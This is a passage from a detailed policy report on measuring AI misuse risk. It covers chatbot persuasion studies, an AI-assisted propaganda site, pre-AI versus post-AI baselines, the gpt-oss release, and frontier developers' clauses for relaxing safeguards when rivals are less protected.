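| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Five to ten months | Fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 | Fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 |

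In the longest of these follow-ups, AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An estimate should therefore use the effect that remains when people vote, donate or otherwise act. Nearly all of the effect remains if a campaign contacts voters the night before an election, but almost none may remain if it contacts them months earlier.

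Participants in the political experiments described here heard from only one side, but rival campaigns can use the same tools. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by 10 points, and two opposing campaigns use equally good ones on the same voters. Their effects might roughly cancel out, leaving opinion where it would have been without chatbots. Each campaign's uplift would still be 10 points, because opinion would shift that far toward its rival if it stopped using its own chatbot.

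Campaigns without much money can also get good tools. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Opposing campaigns may still be unequal, for instance if only one is willing to lie or if they reach different voters.

These experiments also cover a narrow range of people and subjects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly concerns public policy and uses samples from the United States and Britain, so it provides little evidence about persuading someone elsewhere to make a bad investment.

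### Conversations that nobody would otherwise have had

Comparing AI with a human persuader assumes that a human would have been available. That is reasonable for a few hundred conversations, but a million conversations of 14 minutes each, the typical length in the 2026 policy experiments, would take about 233,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 130 skilled persuaders. An automated system can hold the conversations at the same time.

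If nobody would have held those conversations without AI, the right comparison is no message, or whatever adverts the voters would have seen. AI's uplift per conversation is then closer to its 13-point advantage over a neutral chat than to its 4 to 8 point advantage over human persuaders.

This is the best reason for concern about AI persuasion, but it depends on the cost of reaching people. Suppose a human persuader costs $3 a conversation and a chatbot costs 5 cents. If finding each participant costs $3.63, as in the Meta test, AI reduces the total from $6.63 to $3.68, a saving of 44%. If finding participants costs nothing, the saving is 98%. Some operators may have costs close to zero for finding people. Daepp and colleagues reported that campaigns in India can message voters directly. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that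 controlled one of these chatbots, or someone who secretly influenced it, would not have to find an audience.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Field evidence about propagandists' own use of AI is rare, but DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and was part of a Russian influence operation, left an unusually clear record. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023.

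Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the American website The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using AI to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that mentioned GPT-3 and others that described the political slant it had followed.

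The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the change. Its output had slumped in the two months beforehand, so the researchers sensibly used the busier period before the slump as their baseline. Comparing with the slump would have exaggerated AI's effect on output. The range of topics also widened, perhaps because AI could translate Russian stories and give mainstream ones the desired slant.

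To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site equally credible with either set. As in Goldstein and colleagues' survey, AI text was much more persuasive than no text and about as persuasive as the propagandists' existing material.

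In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, the alternative to AI was copying and pasting, rather than employing many writers. The paper describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, which post one handwritten message repeatedly. This tactic has long been common and costs almost nothing. The gain from AI was therefore mostly in volume, variety and originality. Searching for a sentence from a copied article would reveal its source, but searching for a rewritten sentence found nothing.

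This study compares the site before and after it adopted AI, with no similar AI-free site as a control. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues could not rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff. The war between Israel and Hamas also began less than three weeks after the switch to AI, which helps explain why the site covered more international news.

The researchers had no figures for how many people read the articles. If each article drew as many readers as before, the site's audience grew 2.4-fold. If the same readers just had more articles to choose from, AI may not have persuaded any more people. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that, more broadly, AI will make production easier for groups with few resources, but lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult.

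Most of the articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that it could launder invented stories, and may not have been meant to persuade anybody. One of the invented stories accused Ukraine's president of buying luxury yachts. It spread to tens of thousands of social media posts, and members of Congress repeated it. For that purpose, the useful measure is how much AI helped the site pass as genuine, and the credibility ratings suggest it made little difference. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, similar ones appeared under the names of other American cities. AI supplied articles for them, but they could also have been filled by copying and pasting, as DC Weekly had been for more than two years.

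## Whether existing AI models belong in the baseline

When researchers tested GPT-3's propaganda in December 2021, few people had access to another AI model that could write propaganda. Today, someone who can't use a new model can usually use an older one, so the new model's measured uplift depends on whether the baseline includes older models.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Michael Chen and Jide Alaga, describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

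Since ChatGPT was already in use by 2023, a "2023-level" baseline is pre-AI only if researchers also leave out the chatbots of that year.

### The case for each baseline

A post-AI baseline describes the options attackers have now. If a free model already gives them most of the help they would get from a new one, withholding the new one does little to reduce the danger they pose and denies everyone else its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a standard fixed at one date could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It adds that companies may be unable to keep to such a standard without industry-wide or international rules.

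A pre-AI baseline shows the total uplift from AI. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know how many more people can carry out an attack than before AI, whichever model helps them. A pre-AI baseline also stays the same after a reckless release. Under a post-AI baseline, one such release makes every later model look safer, a danger the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different decisions. The post-AI figure estimates how much harm a developer would prevent by withholding one model, while the pre-AI figure estimates how much AI as a whole has helped attackers. A small post-AI figure is therefore weak evidence that the total risk is acceptable, because existing models may already help attackers a lot. In that case, the pre-AI figure would be large, but blocking the latest model would remove little of the risk.

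Chen and Alaga found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. The policies in force in mid-2025 included all of these:

| Company | What it compared a model with | Existing AI models included? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, when assessing risk before safeguards | None newer than 2023 |
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021, for its High threshold in biology and chemistry | No |
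| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information | Yes, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources | Yes, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research or existing tools | Not stated |

A threshold can also have a moving baseline without mentioning AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several developers' cyber thresholds, including a Meta scenario that requires a model to automate an attack either for much less than criminal services charge or in a short time. If criminals use AI to provide those services more cheaply, a model will have to automate the attack for even less to meet the cost condition.

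Magic, a smaller developer, set one of its limits at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, but the threshold as listed doesn't give a date from which to measure the fall. If Magic measured each release against the one before, ten releases that each cut costs by 21% would all stay under the limit, even though together they would cut costs tenfold.

### Ten small steps

Suppose that 2% of novices who attempt some harmful task succeed without AI. Developers then release ten models, each of which raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. Every developer follows the same rule, which allows a release if it raises success by no more than 3 points over its predecessor. (All these figures are invented.)

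| Latest release | Success rate | Rise over the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Fifth | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Tenth | 22% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, but together they raise the success rate by 20 points, from 20 in 1,000 attempts to 220. If the developers had applied the same 3-point limit to a pre-AI baseline, the second release would have failed.

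Nobody in this example cheats or makes a mistake. If the last developer had held its model back, the success rate would have stayed at 20%, so 2 points is the harm that developer could have prevented. The Frontier Model Forum calls the overall pattern "risk creep", and Chen and Alaga warn that each model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

A limit on each release also becomes looser as releases become more frequent. The 3-point rule allows a rise of 3 points a year with annual releases and 36 points a year with monthly ones. A developer whose next model would add 6 points could stay within the rule by releasing one intermediate version first.

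Stating the limit as a ratio permits larger and larger increases over time. If the success rate starts at 2% and each release may raise it by a quarter of its current level, the first release adds only half a point, but the tenth adds 3.7 points and brings the rate to 18.6%. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, which is what happens under this kind of rule.

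The small rise from one model to the next is also much harder to detect than the total rise. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, but only about 40 to have the same chance of detecting the full rise from 2% to 22%. Ten trials of ordinary size could each find no significant difference from the previous model while the whole 20-point rise took place. This is a strong practical reason to include a group without AI, even when the release decision depends on a post-AI comparison.

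Even without gradual steps, marginal risk can be small when total risk is large, if several models could each cause the same harm. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post about AI development, argues that the concept has become a way to justify unacceptable risks. A commenter on the post gave an example about superintelligence, not misuse. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building it, and whichever builds it first has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The commenter calculated the overall chance of catastrophe as 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.88 points. A single developer would create a 72% risk. Each developer can truthfully argue that stopping alone would achieve little, although all three stopping would remove the risk entirely.

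### Fixed dates, double reporting and cumulative limits

A fixed-date baseline would show the rise in the ten-release example, but it has other problems. Once the success rate passes the limit, every later model of similar ability fails the test, including one that is weaker than models anyone can already use. The success rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose better online videos and cheaper equipment raise the success rate without AI from 2% to 5% during the ten releases. AI then accounts for only 17 points of the 20-point rise since the start. A present-day control group without AI would separate the two causes, whereas comparing with the old 2% figure would attribute the whole rise to AI.

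Reporting both figures avoids the choice between baselines. A trial could have one group without AI, one with the best existing models and one with the new model. For the tenth release, it would show a rise of 2 points over existing models and 20 over no AI. Chen and Alaga more modestly recommend that developers clarify which baseline they use and be more transparent about risk factors. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which is important because publishing a 20-point figure doesn't make anyone responsible for that increase.

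A cumulative limit would assign that responsibility. If developers together may raise success by no more than 10 points, the first five releases in the example pass and the sixth fails. But the first five may have come from five different companies, in which case the sixth company's release fails because of increases that company didn't cause. Companies that expect the limit to be reached would also have a reason to release early. A single developer cannot enforce such a limit on its rivals, so the limit would require a regulator or an agreement among developers.

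If the success rate reaches the limit, governments and companies may not need a ban. They could improve defences until the rate falls enough to allow further releases. For a harm that is hard to defend against, however, stopping the sixth release may be the only useful response.

Developers would also have to agree on whose models count. Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If one company made all ten models and included its earlier ones in the baseline, it would find a 2-point rise each time. If it left them out and no other company had released a model, it would find a 20-point rise for the tenth. Excluding a company's own models stops it from raising its own baseline, but two companies releasing models in turn could still raise each other's baselines.

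*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus across the field, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question. Until developers agree on a baseline, it is probably most useful to report both figures, use the post-AI figure to judge what withholding a model would prevent, and set a separate limit on the total.

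### Open-weight models and the NTIA report

Developers can withdraw closed models or add safeguards to them, but they can do neither with open weights once they are released. Suppose success has reached 16% after the seventh release in the example, and a government decides that this is too high. If all seven models were closed, their developers could withdraw them and success would fall back towards 2%. If they were open-weight, the government could stop an eighth release, but the rate would stay near 16% unless defences improved.

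Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, which supports both sides of the baseline dispute. Existing open-weight models therefore belong in a description of an attacker's options. But if developers misjudge a new model and release its weights, they cannot undo the mistake, and the model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took up the issue in a July 2024 report commissioned under an executive order. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

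- it is greater than the risk from comparable closed models
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models
- it goes beyond the risk from weights that are already widely available

This is a demanding post-AI baseline. Suppose novices succeed 2% of the time with web search, 20% with the best existing open-weight model and 22% with a new one. At most 2 percentage points of the new model's effect count as marginal. If a closed model also gives novices a 22% chance, none of the effect counts, even though their success rate is 20 points higher than with web search. NTIA chose the last condition partly because restrictions work best on weights that developers have not yet released. It also cautioned that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

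Most of the public commenters NTIA quotes supported using marginal risk, but they did not all measure it against the same baseline. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security referred to risk beyond that posed by pre-existing technologies. Meta wanted comparisons with those technologies and with closed models, and the Center for Democracy & Technology added smaller AI models whose spread would be hard to control.

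NTIA concluded in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that NTIA advised against immediate restrictions and instead called for new capabilities to monitor the risks.

Including existing models in the baseline creates a timing problem, which NTIA recognised. Researchers mostly study released models, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release, when it is too late to restrict it. By then, its abilities are also part of the baseline for the next model.

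Raman and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion from the same permanence. They accept that comparing a model with other available models can be valuable, but they reject basing an open-weight release on a comparison with the previous one. They call this approach a "slippery slope" and bad risk management. To leave a margin of safety, they suggest keeping models well below the level of human experts, for instance by setting a threshold halfway to that level. The threshold would not change as other developers released more models.

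### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, shows how a post-AI comparison can contribute to a release decision. Because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after release, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model added to existing technology. Raman and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the permanence of a release.

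To estimate the worst case, OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss that it had modified to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Overall, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold. On biology tests, it scored about the same as or slightly higher than the best existing open-weight models. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

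The decision thus drew on both a pre-AI limit, the High threshold in biology, and a post-AI comparison with other open-weight models. Using both is safer than using the post-AI comparison alone. However, OpenAI applied the pre-AI limit indirectly. It inferred from test scores that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, and did not compare novices using gpt-oss with novices limited to 2021 tools.

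Several features of the comparison could have shifted the result:

- OpenAI did not modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so it underestimated what they could do. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.
- For biology, it used a version of o3 without the usual refusals as an upper estimate of what attackers could get from a closed model. If real attackers get less, then o3 is a weaker alternative than the comparison implies.
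- Two of the three main open-weight rivals came out after one set of outside biology tests had finished. On those tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access, but nobody had compared it with the newer rivals.

The last point shows how quickly a post-AI baseline can go out of date. It moved during a single study.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI warned that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to High or Critical levels without any clear jump, and said developers should therefore also consider absolute risk.

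In a forum post on the gpt-oss biology results, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, an average over possible outcomes, most of which might involve no attack. He still thought it would save lives on balance over the longer term. His estimate would have been higher if OpenAI had been the only developer, or if the others had always been at least as safe, because attackers would have had fewer alternatives even though the model itself would be the same. The figure is one person's judgement, and Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High for these weapons.

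### Models that only match what is available

A new model that scores the same as an existing one can still add risk. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which another equally capable model with weak safeguards would not change the amount of misuse. Attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may be more harmful in combination.

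Ease of use can matter more than a higher test score. Suppose 100 people want to attempt an attack. An existing open-weight model would give each of them a 20% chance of success, but only 10 can afford the hardware to run it. The other 90 have a 2% chance without AI. On average, 3.8 attacks succeed (2 with the model and 1.8 without it). A new model with the same 20% success rate runs on an ordinary laptop, so all 100 people use it and an average of 20 attacks succeed. Comparing the models' test scores would show no marginal risk, but the new model adds about 16 successful attacks.

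OpenAI acknowledged that its study measured marginal risk only by test scores, although ease of running or adapting a model might also matter. The study focused on the larger and more capable of the two gpt-oss models. That is the right choice for estimating the most an attacker could do, but the smaller model needs less computing power and so might reach more people. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter had also called for further research on the risk from accessibility and ease of distribution.

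A model's reach also depends on how well known it is. A model from a well-known company may attract people who had never heard of an equally capable rival, and volunteers may write guides and software for it. This attention and support also make the model more useful to everyone else, so they are not reasons to oppose every popular release. But an analyst should estimate the number of likely users as well as the uplift for each.

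An open-weight release can't be recalled, so it can add risk later even if attackers gain nothing on the day of release. Suppose an open-weight model only matches what people can already get from a closed one. If the closed model's developer later improves its safeguards, attackers can switch to the open one, and the marginal risk rises from zero. A baseline for an open-weight release should therefore include closed models only to the extent that attackers can use them, and consider how long that access will last.

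Developers sometimes argue that someone will soon release an equivalent model anyway. If they are right, an early release adds harm only until the equivalent arrives, but that could still mean six months of additional attacks. Koessler and colleagues also warn that including the expected risk from competitors' future systems in the baseline could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to.

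### A Chinese framework for open-weight releases

One recent attempt to settle these questions for open-weight models comes from China. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. They recommend comparing each release with existing tools and proprietary models, and regard the added risk as minimal if a model merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The amount of scrutiny then depends on the closed frontier:

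| Capability of the open-weight release | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring |
| Level with it | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified tests, with community and industry self-governance |

This saves effort on weak models, but the baseline rises as frontier models improve. Suppose the best closed model gives novices a 20% chance of success this year and 40% next year. An open-weight model that gives them 20% would need standardised tests this year but might qualify for simplified ones next year, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. The closed model's safeguards may also prevent attackers from using much of its ability, in which case distance from the frontier is a poor guide to what the open release adds.

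Tse and colleagues partly guard against this. They set red lines for unacceptable outcomes, which suspend a release regardless of what other models can do, and argue that open-weight models should face lower capability thresholds than closed ones. They also recognise that small increases can compound across releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. But they don't specify a cumulative limit, or who should act when the combined increase from several developers is too large. Z.AI also has an interest in the answer because it publishes open-weight models.

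The framework describes a staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then access broadened and the model became available through an online service. The full weights came out only after the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. The stated reason for staging the release was the model's potential for both beneficial and harmful use, so this case is not clear evidence that the developer relied on a marginal-risk argument. But staging gives testers time to check a post-AI comparison while the developer can still change its release plans.

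## When a competitor's safeguards become the baseline

Some developers extend the post-AI comparison from models to safeguards. Their policies allow them to relax the protections on their own model if a rival releases one that is equally capable and less protected, because attackers could use the rival's model anyway. The October 2025 review by Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, traces how this reasoning entered company policies. Of the six frameworks in which it appeared, these four relied on it most clearly:

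| Company | When the idea first appeared | What the policy said in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, for extreme emergencies only | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer's system had High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards |
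| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | It might adjust security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |

The passages that GovAI's review quotes from the other two frameworks, Microsoft's and Amazon's, contain nothing about lowering safeguards in response to a rival.

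Anthropic widened its exception within thirteen months. In 2023, the exception applied only if another developer was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic said it would act only after consulting governments. The later version applied if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk.

Suppose two companies each release a model that would enable the same attack. On a literal reading of Meta's rule, neither model is critical, because the attack could still be carried out with the other. But the attack would be impossible if neither company released its model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

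*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats the use of competitors' risk to justify deployment as new in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, but the Frontier Model Forum had quoted a similar provision that June. The earlier wording allowed weaker security if a model resembled widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The September wording refers instead to public models with weaker security, so a developer can point to a rival's poor security without showing that the rival's model has been harmless.

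Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone citing the 2025 wording from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as current should first check that company's latest text.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, no longer contains the clause about lowering required safeguards. Anthropic removed it in February, when it rewrote the whole policy. The previous policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, except where the competitor clause applied. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

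*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes the headline change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else did so first. That is a little unfair to the new policy, since the old one already allowed an exception in that situation. The bigger change is that Anthropic used to follow the stricter standard by default and now recommends it to everyone.

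For some kinds of misuse, the new text is firmer. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it makes no exception for when a rival's protections are weaker. For the novel-weapons threshold, a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline, which a rival's 2026 release can't raise. However, the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and the board can change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

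Arguments about competitors now belong mainly in the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the company decides that AI poses a high absolute risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by its small marginal contribution, it must explain:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how those comparisons affected its risk assessment
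- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports cover both overall and marginal risk, which should make it harder to hide a large overall risk behind a small marginal one. But Anthropic decides when the extra requirements apply, because it judges whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether the argument played a major role.

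In an appendix, Anthropic also uses competitors' behaviour to raise its own standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying its own work if necessary. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay its work until it can make a strong safety case or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A third commitment applies to models of any capability. When a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

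"Highly capable" refers to automating AI research, not to helping with misuse. A model could therefore be very useful to attackers without triggering the two commitments to delay. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November that it had met the research threshold based on what it expected from future models, though its newest released model had probably not met it. It is unclear how the commitments apply in that situation.

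### The case for adjusting, and OpenAI's conditions

Anthropic describes the issue as a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI says that a rival's unsafe release raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

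This argument has some merit. Safeguards cost money and block or delay some legitimate requests, and they add very little safety if they only send attackers to another website. Williams and colleagues find the argument intuitively reasonable. They suggest that companies may also worry about losing ground to less careful rivals, although none of the frameworks openly gives that as a reason.

But a developer's restraint can influence what rivals do next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company, and he accepts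 that competition can also push standards down. If he is even partly right, a developer that relaxes its safeguards loses some of its influence over rivals, and a comparison of two models on one day would miss that loss.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy attached these conditions to any adjustment:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has created or released such a system without comparable safeguards.
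- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it still lets developers weaken their safeguards considerably. Suppose three developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. If the other three adopted OpenAI's rule, they could all drop to 51% and still be more protective than the fourth. Only the condition about overall risk might stop them, and whether it would depends on what counts as a meaningful increase.

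The arrangement could also continue after the reason for it has gone. If the fourth developer later improves its safeguards to 95%, attackers can move to the three models that now block 51%. OpenAI's clause, as quoted in GovAI's review, doesn't require a company to restore its safeguards when the rival improves its own. An adjustment that ended on a set date, or when the rival's safeguards improved, would be easier to defend.

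### Whether the risk of misuse would stay the same

According to Williams and colleagues, lowering safeguards to match an equally capable rival's leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

An invented example shows what happens when each condition fails. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, and all of them know how to use the developer's model. With its safeguards on, the model gives them no useful help, and they succeed 2% of the time using web search. The rival's model raises their success rate to 20%, and the developer's model would do the same with weaker safeguards.

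| Situation | Successes before the developer relaxes | Successes after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only half the attackers know about the rival's model | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| 30 attackers can't easily switch to it | 14.6 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Using both models together gives a 30% chance | 20 | 30 | 10 |

In the second row, the 50 attackers who know about the rival's model have 10 successes and the other 50 have 1. When the developer relaxes its safeguards, the second group gets the same help as the first.

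Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is most useful to them, because information about dangerous capabilities may not be public. If a famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards, people who have never heard of the rival's model get help they would not have looked for elsewhere.

OpenAI's transparency condition creates a dilemma, because a public statement that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected could direct attackers to it. In the example, such an announcement could raise the number of successes from 11 to 20 even if the developer never relaxed its own safeguards. It would also make the developer's later change look harmless, because everyone would then know about the alternative. A company could reduce this danger by giving the details to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publishing only the decision and a general reason, but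 the public would then have to trust whoever saw the evidence.

Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but not all. Moving from an ordinary chatbot to an open-weight model may require better hardware and more technical skill. An attacker may also have built tools around one model and be reluctant to start again. These obstacles matter most for people with few skills, whom misuse safeguards are often meant to stop.

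A test that finds two models equal on average can hide the benefit of combining them. One might be better at planning and the other at writing code, in which case an attacker would want both.

Researchers could settle some of this for a particular attack by comparing people who have only the rival's model with people who also have the developer's, and by surveying which models likely attackers know about and can run. The control group would need to face whatever refusals and technical difficulties the rival model's users encounter. Without such evidence, a developer that relaxes its safeguards is assuming that its marginal risk is zero.

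### Checking a rival's model

A developer first has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Developers find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data and still couldn't settle whether they had. The threshold concerned AI research rather than misuse, but a competitor with less access will usually find such questions harder.

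Competitors also have reasons to withhold the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That commercial concern is understandable, but those developers would need the evidence to compare their models fairly with Anthropic's.

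If a company relies on public announcements instead, it may overestimate the rival's abilities, because developers choose which tests to publish and sometimes exaggerate. It is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the rival's safeguards. The rival may keep its monitoring secret so that attackers can't learn to avoid it, and outsiders who see only the model's answers may miss measures taken before release. Two developers can also get equal protection from different techniques, so a model that lacks a particular filter may still be well protected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to judge even their own safeguards.

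Both errors make relaxing safeguards look safer than it is. Competitive pressure may make these errors more common, since a company that wants to release sooner has little reason to look for safeguards it has overlooked.

Having more rivals also makes a mistake more likely, because a finding about any one of them can justify an adjustment. Suppose a developer assesses six well-protected rivals and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is inadequately protected. If the errors are independent, it has a 47% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.9⁶). The developer could reduce this chance by requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the finding, or by asking the rival to respond before adjusting the baseline.

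Some comparisons are much easier because anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model directly, and developers have sometimes worked together to evaluate each other's models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information, publicly or privately, to make this possible. This would help with verification and stop any one company from falling below the baseline, but the baseline could still fall if a company ignored the promise.

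### Falling standards and the moral objection

Even perfect information would not prevent standards from falling. Williams and colleagues say that one careless release could lead several companies to cut their safeguards at once, or each could make small cuts that seem justified on their own and go unnoticed as they add up. The second is a form of the Frontier Model Forum's "risk creep". Unlike in the ten-release example, the risk can rise without any model becoming more capable, because developers are removing protection from existing models.

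One company's policy can also affect another's. Under its framework, Meta weighed benefits as well as risks for models below the critical threshold, which could lead it to release a model with fewer safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that companies that compare themselves with Meta could then reduce their own safeguards.

Some critics reject the reasoning on moral grounds. One imagines a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, and argues that this would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless. The arithmetic supports the critic here, because the second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them if their accidents are independent.

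Misuse can differ from the laboratory comparison, because an attacker who already has one suitable model may gain nothing from another. The comparison is closer to accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, where more users of poorly protected models mean more people harmed. It also fits the risk of losing control of an AI system. Williams and colleagues note that if one model carries a 1% chance of this, a second could double the probability. A clause that makes sense for one misuse threat may therefore be wrong for other risks from the same model.

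A defender of the developers replied that they build AI because they believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not because their marginal risk is small. The critic answered that the objection was to the role of marginal risk in policy, regardless of individuals' motives. Both can be right, because a developer may improve the odds overall and still use a marginal-risk clause to justify a particular release that worsens them. The defender's reply is therefore a stronger argument for having a careful company than for letting it become less careful.

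### The transport and asbestos comparisons

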